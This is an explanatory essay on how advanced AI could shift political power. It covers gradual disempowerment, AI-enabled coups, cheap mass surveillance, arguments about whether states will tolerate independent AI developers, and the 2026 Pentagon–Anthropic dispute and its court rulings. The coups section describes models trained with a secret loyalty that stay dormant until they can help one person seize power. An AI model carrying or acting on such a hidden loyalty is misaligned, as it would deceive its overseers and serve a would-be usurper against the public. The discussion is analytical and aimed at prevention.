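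The theory depends on how long this could go on before people stopped it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for the mechanisms they leave out, and observes that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted as people lose power. Mass unemployment would give voters a strong reason to interrupt it while they still had influence. If organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, voters would have decades to respond. Kulveit and colleagues answer that automation would weaken voters' position at the same time. That is plausible if competition between countries is intense, but they have no historical case of a whole population losing its economic role while keeping the vote.

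In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores a "tail risk", an unlikely but serious outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He says that AI might instead bring great abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

A coup needs people to arrest the opposition, guard the broadcasters and keep the ministries running, and each of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could remove the need for these people, so that a small group or even one person might seize power in an established democracy.

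"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally rather than to the law or an office. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until it had a chance to help that person take power. Or a few people could have sole access to a model far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

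This applies to both heads of government and company executives. A president could order the armed forces to use obedient AI. An executive could build a hidden loyalty into the systems the army buys, or keep the best model for the company's own use. Taking AI away from developers would therefore reduce the risk of a corporate coup but make it easier for a head of government to stage one. Leaving developers unsupervised would do the reverse.

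Replacing people with AI could make a coup easier to carry out. If a coup needs 20 commanders who each decide independently and have a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model replaced them, the copies would probably all make the same decision, and the chance could be close to 90%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and the human figure could be well above 12%. Uniformity could also protect people, because if a model reliably refused to help with a coup, every copy would refuse.

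Human refusal has mattered at critical moments. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives the example of the East German border guards who did not shoot when crowds came to cross the Berlin Wall in 1989. He also describes Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Patel concludes that AI systems should have a robust moral sense of their own. He acknowledges that people will disagree about whether a refusal is principled or a malfunction, and that someone has to choose the principles.

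People don't always refuse. Chinese soldiers fired on protesters in Beijing five months before the Berlin Wall fell. People can also stop exercising judgement while they are still formally in charge. Henry Farrell's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war* quotes a *+972 Magazine* report, based on sources inside the Israeli military, about Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as targets. One source said staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account. If it is accurate, keeping a person in the chain of command does little good when that person has neither the time nor the information to disagree.

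Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree that AI must not help anyone stage a coup, to have outsiders inspect models for secret loyalties, and to give several institutions access to the strongest systems. These measures don't depend on people keeping their jobs, but they do depend on inspectors being able to find a loyalty that a skilled engineer has tried to hide, which is an unsolved technical problem.

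### The falling price of surveillance

Governments have never had enough staff to watch every camera or read every message. Patel thinks AI will remove that limit, and he estimates the cost of monitoring the roughly 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States. He assumes a model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds. Each frame takes about 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process text and images, and reading a million tokens with an open model costs about $0.10.

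One frame every ten seconds is about 3.15 million frames per camera per year. For 100 million cameras, that is 315 trillion frames, or 315 quadrillion tokens. Processing them would cost about $31.5 billion a year, about 0.6% of federal revenue. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year. The table also shows the results if the price falls only fivefold a year.

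| Years from now | Prices fall fivefold a year | Prices fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |
| 1 | $6.3 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 2 | $1.3 billion | $315 million |
| 3 | $252 million | $32 million |
| 4 | $50 million | $3.2 million |

The slower rate hardly changes the conclusion. A thousandfold drop in cost takes three years if the cost falls tenfold each year, and about four years and four months if it falls fivefold. Watching one frame per second with a model ten times as expensive would cost 100 times as much, but would delay affordability by only two or three years.

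These sums cover only the cost of having a model read the images. A real system would face other obstacles:

- **Access to the feeds.** Homeowners, shops and local authorities run many of the cameras, and some record only to a local disk. A government would have to buy, demand or steal the footage.
- **Bandwidth and storage.** At 100 kilobytes a frame, the cameras would send about a terabyte every second. The cost of moving and storing data doesn't fall as fast as the price of AI.
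- **Written output.** The $0.10 covers what the model reads. Developers usually charge more for what it writes, and the system would also have to connect sightings of one person across many cameras.
- **Law.** The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches. Patel writes that it gives no protection to data people share with a bank, phone company or email provider. This is too sweeping, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for a phone's past location records.
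- **Error.** The system would examine 864 billion frames a day. If it raised a false alarm on just one frame in a million, officials would receive 864,000 false alarms daily.

A government could avoid some of these obstacles by using data that companies already sell. Farrell notes that an executive order forbids the National Security Agency from deliberately spying on Americans, but that no strong legal control stops the US military from buying data that companies have gathered about them. Language models could then combine separate records into a detailed profile of each person. He does not expect errors to prevent this, and fears that a bureaucracy would act on mismatched records and harm the wrong people.

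Patel admired Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance, but expects open models to make such refusals futile by 2028 at the latest. With cheap surveillance, officials could identify organisers early, which would weaken the threat of revolt that Eibl and Hertog credit for Oman's welfare spending.

### What could preserve people's influence

A person's vote doesn't depend on the value of their work. Retired people earn no wages, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote in large numbers. This is a good reply to Drago and Laine for working democracies, and it fits the evidence that countries that were already democratic coped better with oil. Pensioners are a favourable case, though, because today's workers pay for their pensions and expect to claim their own. A country where almost no one worked would have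 no such group to share the cost, and voters would have to keep taxing AI companies that could threaten to move abroad.

Courts help in a similar way, since a judge can rule for someone who pays no tax. But other people have to carry out the ruling. Elections and courts therefore protect much less against a coup, in which someone with enough loyal force ignores them both. They only partly address gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to continue and worry about how little the winners would control.

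Cheap AI could also make citizens more effective. A tenants' group could search thousands of planning documents, a defendant could afford a thorough legal argument, and a local newspaper could check a ministry's accounts line by line. Such uses are the best answer to the worry that AI will make government too complicated for outsiders to follow. Patel doubts that they would offset the state's advantages, because he thinks AI multiplies whatever power people already have, and the state starts with a monopoly on legitimate force. His doubt is persuasive about policing and war, but less so about scandals and lawsuits, where a few people with good evidence can defeat a much larger organisation. Better evidence would still be little use against an armed group that had stopped obeying the courts.

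People who lost their wages could also live on a share of the profits, through company shares, a public fund or direct payments. Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident. Wide ownership would address the economic part of both the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment, because people would still have money to spend and companies would still have a reason to serve them. But it would not replace workers' power to stop production by staying at home, and shares are only as secure as the courts' ability to protect them. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, so its citizens could make the government share the money. Setting up such a fund would be harder in a country where people had already lost their bargaining power.

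## Why might a state refuse to tolerate an independent developer?

A government that replaced workers, soldiers and officials with AI would need its people less, but it would depend heavily on whoever supplied the AI. In March 2026, writing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Ben Thompson and Noah Smith each argued that no state would accept such dependence on a private company. Thompson based his argument on how nuclear weapons limit what governments can do, and Smith based his on what makes something a state. Their arguments apply to any government and any developer whose AI becomes powerful enough.

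### Thompson's argument from nuclear weapons

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Thompson took up a comparison that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made in January. Amodei had said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson asked what would follow if people took this literally. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

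1. Laws and rights depend in the end on someone with enough force to uphold them. Nobody can enforce international law against a powerful state, so power decides who is right.
2. A few capabilities are strong enough to limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, but not North Korea, which has them.
3. AI may become as powerful as nuclear weapons, or more so.
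4. A developer that keeps the final say over how the government uses such AI is building a power base that could rival the US military.
5. A state will not let an independent power base grow while it can still prevent it.

Thompson concluded that the government will destroy a developer on this path, or remove its chief executive, unless the company accepts a subordinate position and lets Congress and the president decide how its models are used.

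He accepted that current models were obviously not powerful enough to rival the US military, so his argument is aimed at people who share Amodei's expectations. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology rejects the third premise and so can reject the conclusion while accepting the rest of the reasoning.

The first premise comes from "realism", a school of thought in international relations. Realism is a theory, although its name makes it sound like plain observation, according to ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025), a post on a history blog. Realists hold that states try to maximise their power, do so more or less rationally, and are not restrained by custom or international law. The theory describes relations between countries, which have no court above them.

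Thompson extended it to life inside a country. In an interview with the technology talk show TBPN, he said that he ultimately pays his taxes because people with guns would otherwise take him to jail. That is true, but those people also follow rules about whom they may arrest. Thompson himself described a case in which a statute may have limited the Pentagon's power over a company. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Thompson pointed out that the law seemed to give Hegseth authority only over work on government contracts, so Amazon could go on hosting Claude for its other customers.

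The fourth premise treats the ability to refuse a state help as if it were the ability to fight it. North Korea is dangerous to attack because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for certain purposes, but this gave it no means of retaliating. A developer would resemble North Korea only if it could use its AI against the state, for example by disabling military networks. A developer that the army couldn't replace as a supplier would have a lesser kind of power, which a government could reduce by paying for alternatives.

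### How far the nuclear comparison goes

No government has faced a private nuclear power, so nobody knows for certain how one would respond. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), describes a hypothetical company called McBombalds that keeps its own nuclear arsenal and assures everyone that its executives are trustworthy. The essay acknowledges that the right response isn't obvious and that no private corporation actually developed the bomb.

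Companies such as DuPont ran factories for the wartime bomb programme, but the government owned the factories and the weapons. In 1946 Congress gave the government ownership of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need, and did not allow private ownership until 1964. This is the best historical evidence for Thompson's prediction, because the United States kept the essential ingredient out of private hands even in peacetime. But the government had owned the technology from the start and did not have to take it from a company with millions of customers.

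On TBPN, Thompson explained why AI had developed differently. He compared it to early Intel, whose co-founder Robert Noyce was willing to sell chips to the government but not to design chips for it. Government orders were guaranteed but small, and the government would have taken the company's intellectual property. Chips needed so much investment before the first sale that Intel had to find the largest possible market. Thompson thinks AI companies need a large market even more. He put government contracts in the single-digit billions of dollars, while the industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year. Private companies therefore built the technology first, with the government as one customer among many, and they expected the usual rights of private property.

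He also noted that uranium is easier to control than software. Inspectors can track fissile material and spot the facilities that enrich it, whereas a model's weights are a file that someone can copy. This difficulty could either encourage officials to intervene early or convince them that full control is impossible.

### Smith's argument from the monopoly on force

Smith agreed with Thompson, but in Noahpinion he put the argument in terms of the state's monopoly on force:

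1. A state must have a monopoly on the use of force. If a private militia could defeat it, the state could no longer make laws or protect the public.
2. States therefore limit the weapons that private citizens can own. Americans may own guns, but they can't own nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns.
3. Many people in the AI industry expect the best models to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb.
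4. A company with full control of such a model would in effect possess a weapon of that kind.
5. Any state will therefore try to take control of the best AI in some way once it seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

Smith pointed out that the owner of one nuclear bomb couldn't defeat the whole US military but could still destroy a city without the military being able to prevent it. On this view, a developer could break the state's monopoly on force long before it matched the state's power.

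Smith's argument also applies to developers that cooperate. Thompson was mainly concerned with a company that insists on deciding how the military uses its models, so a company that dropped that demand would satisfy him. Smith is concerned about a company having the weapon in the first place. A developer that agreed to every request from the Pentagon would still have it, and could change its mind.

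Smith thought developers had to either overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, but submission can take many forms. Arms manufacturers, for example, hold weapons with the state's permission. Smith himself asked why the United States doesn't regulate AI agents as it regulates guns and tanks. He also said that the public may own cars, even though a driver can use one to commit mass murder, because restricting them like guns would devastate the economy. A government could license AI developers, inspect them and forbid certain uses without taking them over. Smith's premises give a state good reason to demand authority over the most dangerous uses of AI, but they don't show that it would have to go further.

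### Why a state might act early

Research on the causes of war may explain why a government would start a damaging fight with a developer now, even if the best models are not yet as powerful as nuclear weapons.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states ever fight when war causes losses on both sides. Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 by fighting. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so any peaceful deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory is better for both. Fearon showed that such deals exist under very broad conditions, so a theory of war has to explain why leaders don't reach them.

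The two sides may have different information and reasons to hide it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but can't trust each other to keep it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise of peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't build trust, because trusting the wrong person even once can be fatal.

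A large enough advantage from attacking first can prevent two sides, A and B, from keeping the peace. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s its chance if B does. If c_A and c_B are the harm war would do to each side, peace can sustain itself only if p_f − p_s is less than c_A + c_B. In a dispute between a state and a developer, surprise might matter because a warning would give the company time to copy its model to another country.

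A commitment problem also arises when one side is becoming stronger. The rising side can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it can demand better terms. The declining side may fight now because it expects a bad deal later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005), a set of university lecture notes, applies this reasoning to preventive wars. Thompson worries about a similar case between countries. He thinks that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects and China can't buy advanced chips, China's best move could be to destroy the Taiwanese factories that make them.

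### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the state and a developer both want control of a powerful AI system, and control is worth 100 in each of two periods. They can have a showdown, such as a legal or political fight for the company, which reduces each side's payoff by 15. Whoever wins a showdown in the first period keeps control in both periods.

The state has a 90% chance of winning now. If it acts, it can expect 0.9 × 200 − 15 = 165.

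If the state waits, the developer might give it full control in the first period, worth 100. But suppose the state's chance of winning a showdown then falls to 30%. A showdown in the second period would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55 to the developer, so the developer can refuse any deal that gives it less. The state would get at most 45 in that period, and 145 in total. Acting now is worth 165 to the state, so it acts now.

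If the state's chance of winning falls only to 80%, the developer can demand just 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5. The state can then get up to 100 + 95 = 195 by waiting, so it has no reason to act.

In the case where the state's chance falls to 30%, both sides would gain if the developer could make a binding promise to leave the state 70 in the second period. The state would get 100 + 70 = 170, more than the 165 it expects from a showdown. The developer would keep 30, more than the 0.1 × 200 − 15 = 5 it expects from a showdown. But without a way to bind itself, the developer would have every reason to break the promise in the second period and demand 55.

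| Case | State acts now | State waits, at most | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls to 30% | 165 | 145 | Acts |
| Chance of winning falls to 80% | 165 | 195 | Waits |
| Falls to 30%, but the developer is bound to leave it 70 | 165 | 170 | Waits |

With these numbers, the state acts if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 50%. It is more willing to wait if a showdown would do more damage. If each side would lose 30 instead of 15, acting would be worth 150 and waiting up to 160, so the state would wait even if its chance fell to 30%. A government might face losses that large if its army already relied on the developer's model, or if its stock market depended on AI companies.

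The example shows how a government could attack a developer that had done nothing wrong and was still much weaker than the state. It also shows that great power alone doesn't cause a conflict. The developer has to be gaining power quickly, the state has to notice, and both must lack a reliable way of making promises.

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel says he thinks Anthropic could survive the supply-chain-risk designation today. But he argues that if AI became part of how every product is built and run, contractors that had to choose between their AI supplier and a small Pentagon contract might drop the Pentagon. The government's threats would then be much weaker than they are now.

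Fearon's theory fits wars better than domestic disputes because, within a country, a court can order a developer that breaks a contract to comply, and the police can enforce the order. The commitment problem would be as severe as it is between countries only if the developer became strong enough to ignore the courts. Before then, the developer may have more trouble trusting the state than the state has trusting it, because a government can change the law and controls the police who would have to enforce a judgment against it.

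A developer and the government might be able to share control of AI, though some people might object that one of them must have the final say. Slantchev mentions shared control and side payments as possible ways to divide a prize that seems indivisible, and Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems too. If the developer and the government trusted each other to keep an agreement, the developer could give up the final say in return for money, or each could have a veto over certain uses.

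### When rulers obstruct new technology

The commitment problem treats the state as a single player, but the people who run it may care more about keeping their positions than about the state's interests. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why some rulers have obstructed technology that would have made their countries richer. They described a "political replacement effect", in which innovation erodes the advantages that keep rulers in power and makes them more likely to be replaced. A ruler may therefore give up economic growth to keep a firmer hold on power.

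Another example with invented numbers shows why this doesn't affect every ruler. Suppose holding power is worth 100 without a new technology and 120 with it.

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power without the technology | Chance with it | Expected value without it | Expected value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little competition, but vulnerable to change | 90% | 60% | 90 | 72 |
| Very secure | 99% | 97% | 99 | 116 |
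| Strong competition | 50% | 50% | 50 | 60 |

Only the ruler in the top row gains by obstructing the technology. A very secure ruler can enjoy the extra wealth with little risk. A ruler who already faces strong competition has less advantage to lose, and a rival could promise the public the technology's benefits.

Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted. They also argued that obstruction is more likely when holding power is very valuable, and less likely when a country faces a foreign threat. Russia's rulers, for example, became much keener on railways after losing the Crimean War.

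American presidents face strong opposition at home and a technological rival in China, so under the theory they have little reason to hold AI back. But AI might greatly increase the value of holding office, which would make leaders more afraid of losing it. A leader who worries that a developer's model will help the opposition could try to slow it down, or could try to take control of it so that it helps the government instead.

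The replacement effect concerns leaders rather than lasting institutions. A model that helped opposition parties campaign might threaten a president without threatening the army or the courts. Thompson and Smith write about a threat to the state itself, which each new leader would inherit.

### AI as industrialisation

Patel accepts that a government would not let a private company with the only nuclear weapons decide how the government could use them. But he thinks the comparison with AI is wrong for two reasons.

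Patel argues first that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialisation, with thousands of uses across the economy. The industrial revolution also changed the world and led to terrible new weapons, including bombers, poison gas and eventually nuclear bombs. Free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons and uses, without giving the government the right to requisition any factory or destroy any manufacturer that refused its terms. Patel wants them to treat AI the same way, for example by banning cyberattacks whether or not the attacker uses AI, and by limiting how governments can use the technology.

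Most of what a powerful model does is harmless, and a state that seized one as a weapon would also take over a large part of the economy. This is a good objection to Smith's claim that controlling such a model is equivalent to owning a nuclear bomb. States also allowed private ownership of most factories for two centuries while their armies depended on what the factories made, which counts against Thompson's prediction.

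But industrial power was spread over many factories, each of which made only a few things. A textile mill couldn't quickly switch to making explosives. A single AI model can both write business letters and search for flaws in military software, so a government can't easily leave the useful part in private hands and control only the weapon. Governments have also directed private industry during wars. If officials came to see competition over AI as something like a permanent war, they might find the wartime precedents more relevant than the peacetime ones.

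### Several suppliers

Patel's other reason is that Anthropic has about half a dozen competitors. A government that dislikes its terms can sign a voluntary contract with one of them, so it has a very weak case for overriding the company's property rights. He agrees with Thompson about what should happen with a single supplier. He says it would be unacceptable for a private company to be the only entity that could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, if its lead might let it take over the world. But he expects many companies to remain competitive, and he describes this as the crux of the disagreement.

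A state would be no safer with several AI companies than with one. Smith had already considered this case, and wrote that if each company had its own superintelligence, a small group of "warlords" would rule the world and the US government would be just another "legacy organization".

Competition therefore addresses Thompson's concern better than Smith's. A state that wants access to AI without conditions can turn to another company, but one that wants nobody else to have a superweapon is worse off if six companies have one. Competition could still help such a state by preventing any company from becoming too strong. In the worked example, the state's chance of winning might then fall to 80% instead of 30%. The company with the best model would know that the government could turn to its rivals, and the rivals would have reason to help.

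Patel's objection is strong at present because the government has several suppliers. It would become much weaker if automated research gave one company a lead that the others couldn't close.

Thompson wants many suppliers for his own reasons. He wrote in Stratechery that a world with only closed AI systems would give their owners unimaginable power, and that more AI, including open models, would be safer because AI is the best defence against AI. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the United States has only two options. If open models prevent any company from building an independent power base, the government may not need to subordinate or destroy the company. In a later column, Thompson wrote that Anthropic's growth made it more important to find a compromise with the government, which also suggests that more than two outcomes are possible.

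### Whether this was the government's motive

Robert Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, largely agrees that very powerful AI might justify government intervention. But he doubts this concern explains what the Pentagon did to Anthropic. If officials believed companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, he would expect them to deal with the whole industry, try to stop China from stealing the designs, propose laws to Congress and keep AI researchers on their side. Instead they punished one company for rejecting their terms. Accepting looser terms, as OpenAI and xAI did, would not make a company less dangerous if it might soon rival the US military.

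Patel also guesses that Hegseth was not yet thinking about AI in such grand terms. Thompson might reply that the officials' reasons don't matter much, because people who hold power often resist a rival before they can explain why it is dangerous. That could be true, but this reply would make his theory hard to test, since almost any punishment of a developer would then count as evidence for it.

A less dramatic explanation, from Fearon's work, is that states sometimes fight over something minor to protect their reputation, because giving way once might encourage others to make demands. Some people explain the American wars in Korea and Vietnam this way. Similarly, a defence ministry with thousands of suppliers might punish one that sets conditions so that the others don't try it, whether or not the ministry believes in superintelligence. This explanation fits the treatment of a single company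 better than the theory of a preventive attack does. The dispute is therefore only weak evidence that states already see developers as rivals for power.

The state and the developer may also have misjudged each other. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't prove its strength without revealing its plans. A developer has a similar difficulty with an unreleased model. It has reasons to impress investors and reassure regulators, so officials may not believe what it tells either group.

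### Prediction and justification

Wiblin also criticizes Thompson for moving from predicting coercion to recommending that people accept it. Powerful governments may well punish companies that defy them, but that doesn't make the punishment right. A shopkeeper may decide to pay a criminal gang because he expects a broken window if he refuses, but the gang still has no right to the money.

On TBPN, Thompson replied to critics who had accused him of supporting fascism. He said his article did not judge whether events were good or bad, and he wished he had made that clearer. When he called an independent developer intolerable, he meant "intolerable to those with power". He shared Anthropic's concern about surveillance and wanted Congress to pass a law about it. He regretted directing the whole article at Anthropic, because this made it look like a defence of the White House.

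That fairly describes Thompson's central argument, but not his whole essay. He also made judgements about what should happen, writing that he didn't want a San Francisco executive to make these decisions and that cheering for one to do so would lead to an even more despotic future. The technology blog Birchtree accused him of an absurd reversal, because he had previously defended American companies against much milder pressure, such as Biden officials asking Twitter to enforce its own rules. His consistency has little bearing on whether his prediction is correct, but it matters to readers who want to know whether he was only predicting.

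Justifying the government's position requires a different argument, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, offered one. Thompson admired it but kept it separate from his own. Luckey argued that elected leaders should regulate the military, and that even simple-sounding restrictions require difficult decisions. If a contract bans autonomous weapons except for defence, someone has to decide whether protecting an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast counts as defence. A company that enforces the restriction would be making military policy. Thompson added on TBPN that if the law isn't the standard, a private executive has to decide.

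Wiblin accepts that this could be a good reason to end a contract and find an easier supplier, but not to punish the company, because a democracy also lets people refuse to work on projects they oppose. He suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might even welcome some restrictions, as a safeguard against a less scrupulous successor. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans favoured letting AI companies limit how the military uses their products over giving it a free hand, by almost two to one.

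Patel likewise denies that companies have a duty to help an elected leader violate people's rights. He agrees with Thompson that it is crazy to trust private companies with superintelligence, but he thinks nobody is qualified to manage it and doesn't see why the Pentagon or the White House would be better.

A prediction can still affect what people ought to do. If resistance were certain to fail and would leave everyone worse off, a developer would have a practical reason to give in. But whether resistance fails depends partly on how many people resist. In the worked example, raising the losses from a showdown from 15 to 30 made the state wait. Lawsuits, public opposition and the departure of skilled researchers could increase the harm a government suffers by attacking a developer. If judges, investors and employees decided that coercion was inevitable and stopped opposing it, the government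 would lose less by using it and would therefore be more likely to do so.

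## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

The dispute that prompted Thompson's column lasted for most of 2026. Two lawsuits made private emails and internal memos public, so outsiders can compare what officials announced with what they wrote to Anthropic at the time. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and ruled for Anthropic. An appeals court in Washington reviewed a second version of the same sanction and ruled for the Pentagon.

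### The contract and its two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under President Biden. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic took in roughly $200 million every two days in the first half of 2026, so losing the agreement alone would have done the company little harm.

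The Pentagon's usage policy allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human deciding each time. These prohibitions were in the contract, but no technical measure enforced them. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and the monitoring software in Claude Gov could neither report to the company nor block a request.

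Officials raised no security objection to these terms at first. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and their subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

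Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". The military can lawfully buy commercial data about Americans, so a promise from the Pentagon to obey the law would not have ruled out the surveillance that worried him. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

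### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to a statement by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

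Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have forced cloud companies such as Amazon and Google to choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest customers.

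Agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March, and his letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording, writing, "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI had by then taken Anthropic's place, having announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the ban, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" term. It said it had kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, and would protect them by running its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved. But the weapons clause OpenAI published applied only where law or Pentagon policy required human control, so the Pentagon could loosen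 it by changing its policy. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI's supporters could reply that a company with its own software and staff in the system has more practical protection than one with a written promise it can't check.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. One was section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which originated in 2010, when Congress worried that global supply chains would let enemies tamper with military computers. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons.

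Section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. After a review by several agencies, the exclusion can also extend to the civilian government, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. No administration had publicly used such procurement laws against an American company before.

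Congress requires companies to challenge a section 4713 order directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation and the two social media posts in Lin's court in California. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| Date (2026) | California: section 3252 and the posts | Washington: section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the measures | |
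| 8 April | | Judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin strikes the measures down | |
| 25 September | | Judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | | The government opposes a rehearing |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond before punishing it. She also found that section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The law required him to consider less intrusive measures, and the record described none. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

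The judges in Washington were more deferential. In April they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). In September the majority rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims and found that the Pentagon had acted reasonably.

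The ruling depended largely on the word "manipulate". The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes the company's petition. On that reading, a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

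Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). But Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the order to every federal agency or the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

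The case was still open in late November. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the administration urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, arguing that it raised no legal questions of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

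### The Pentagon's case

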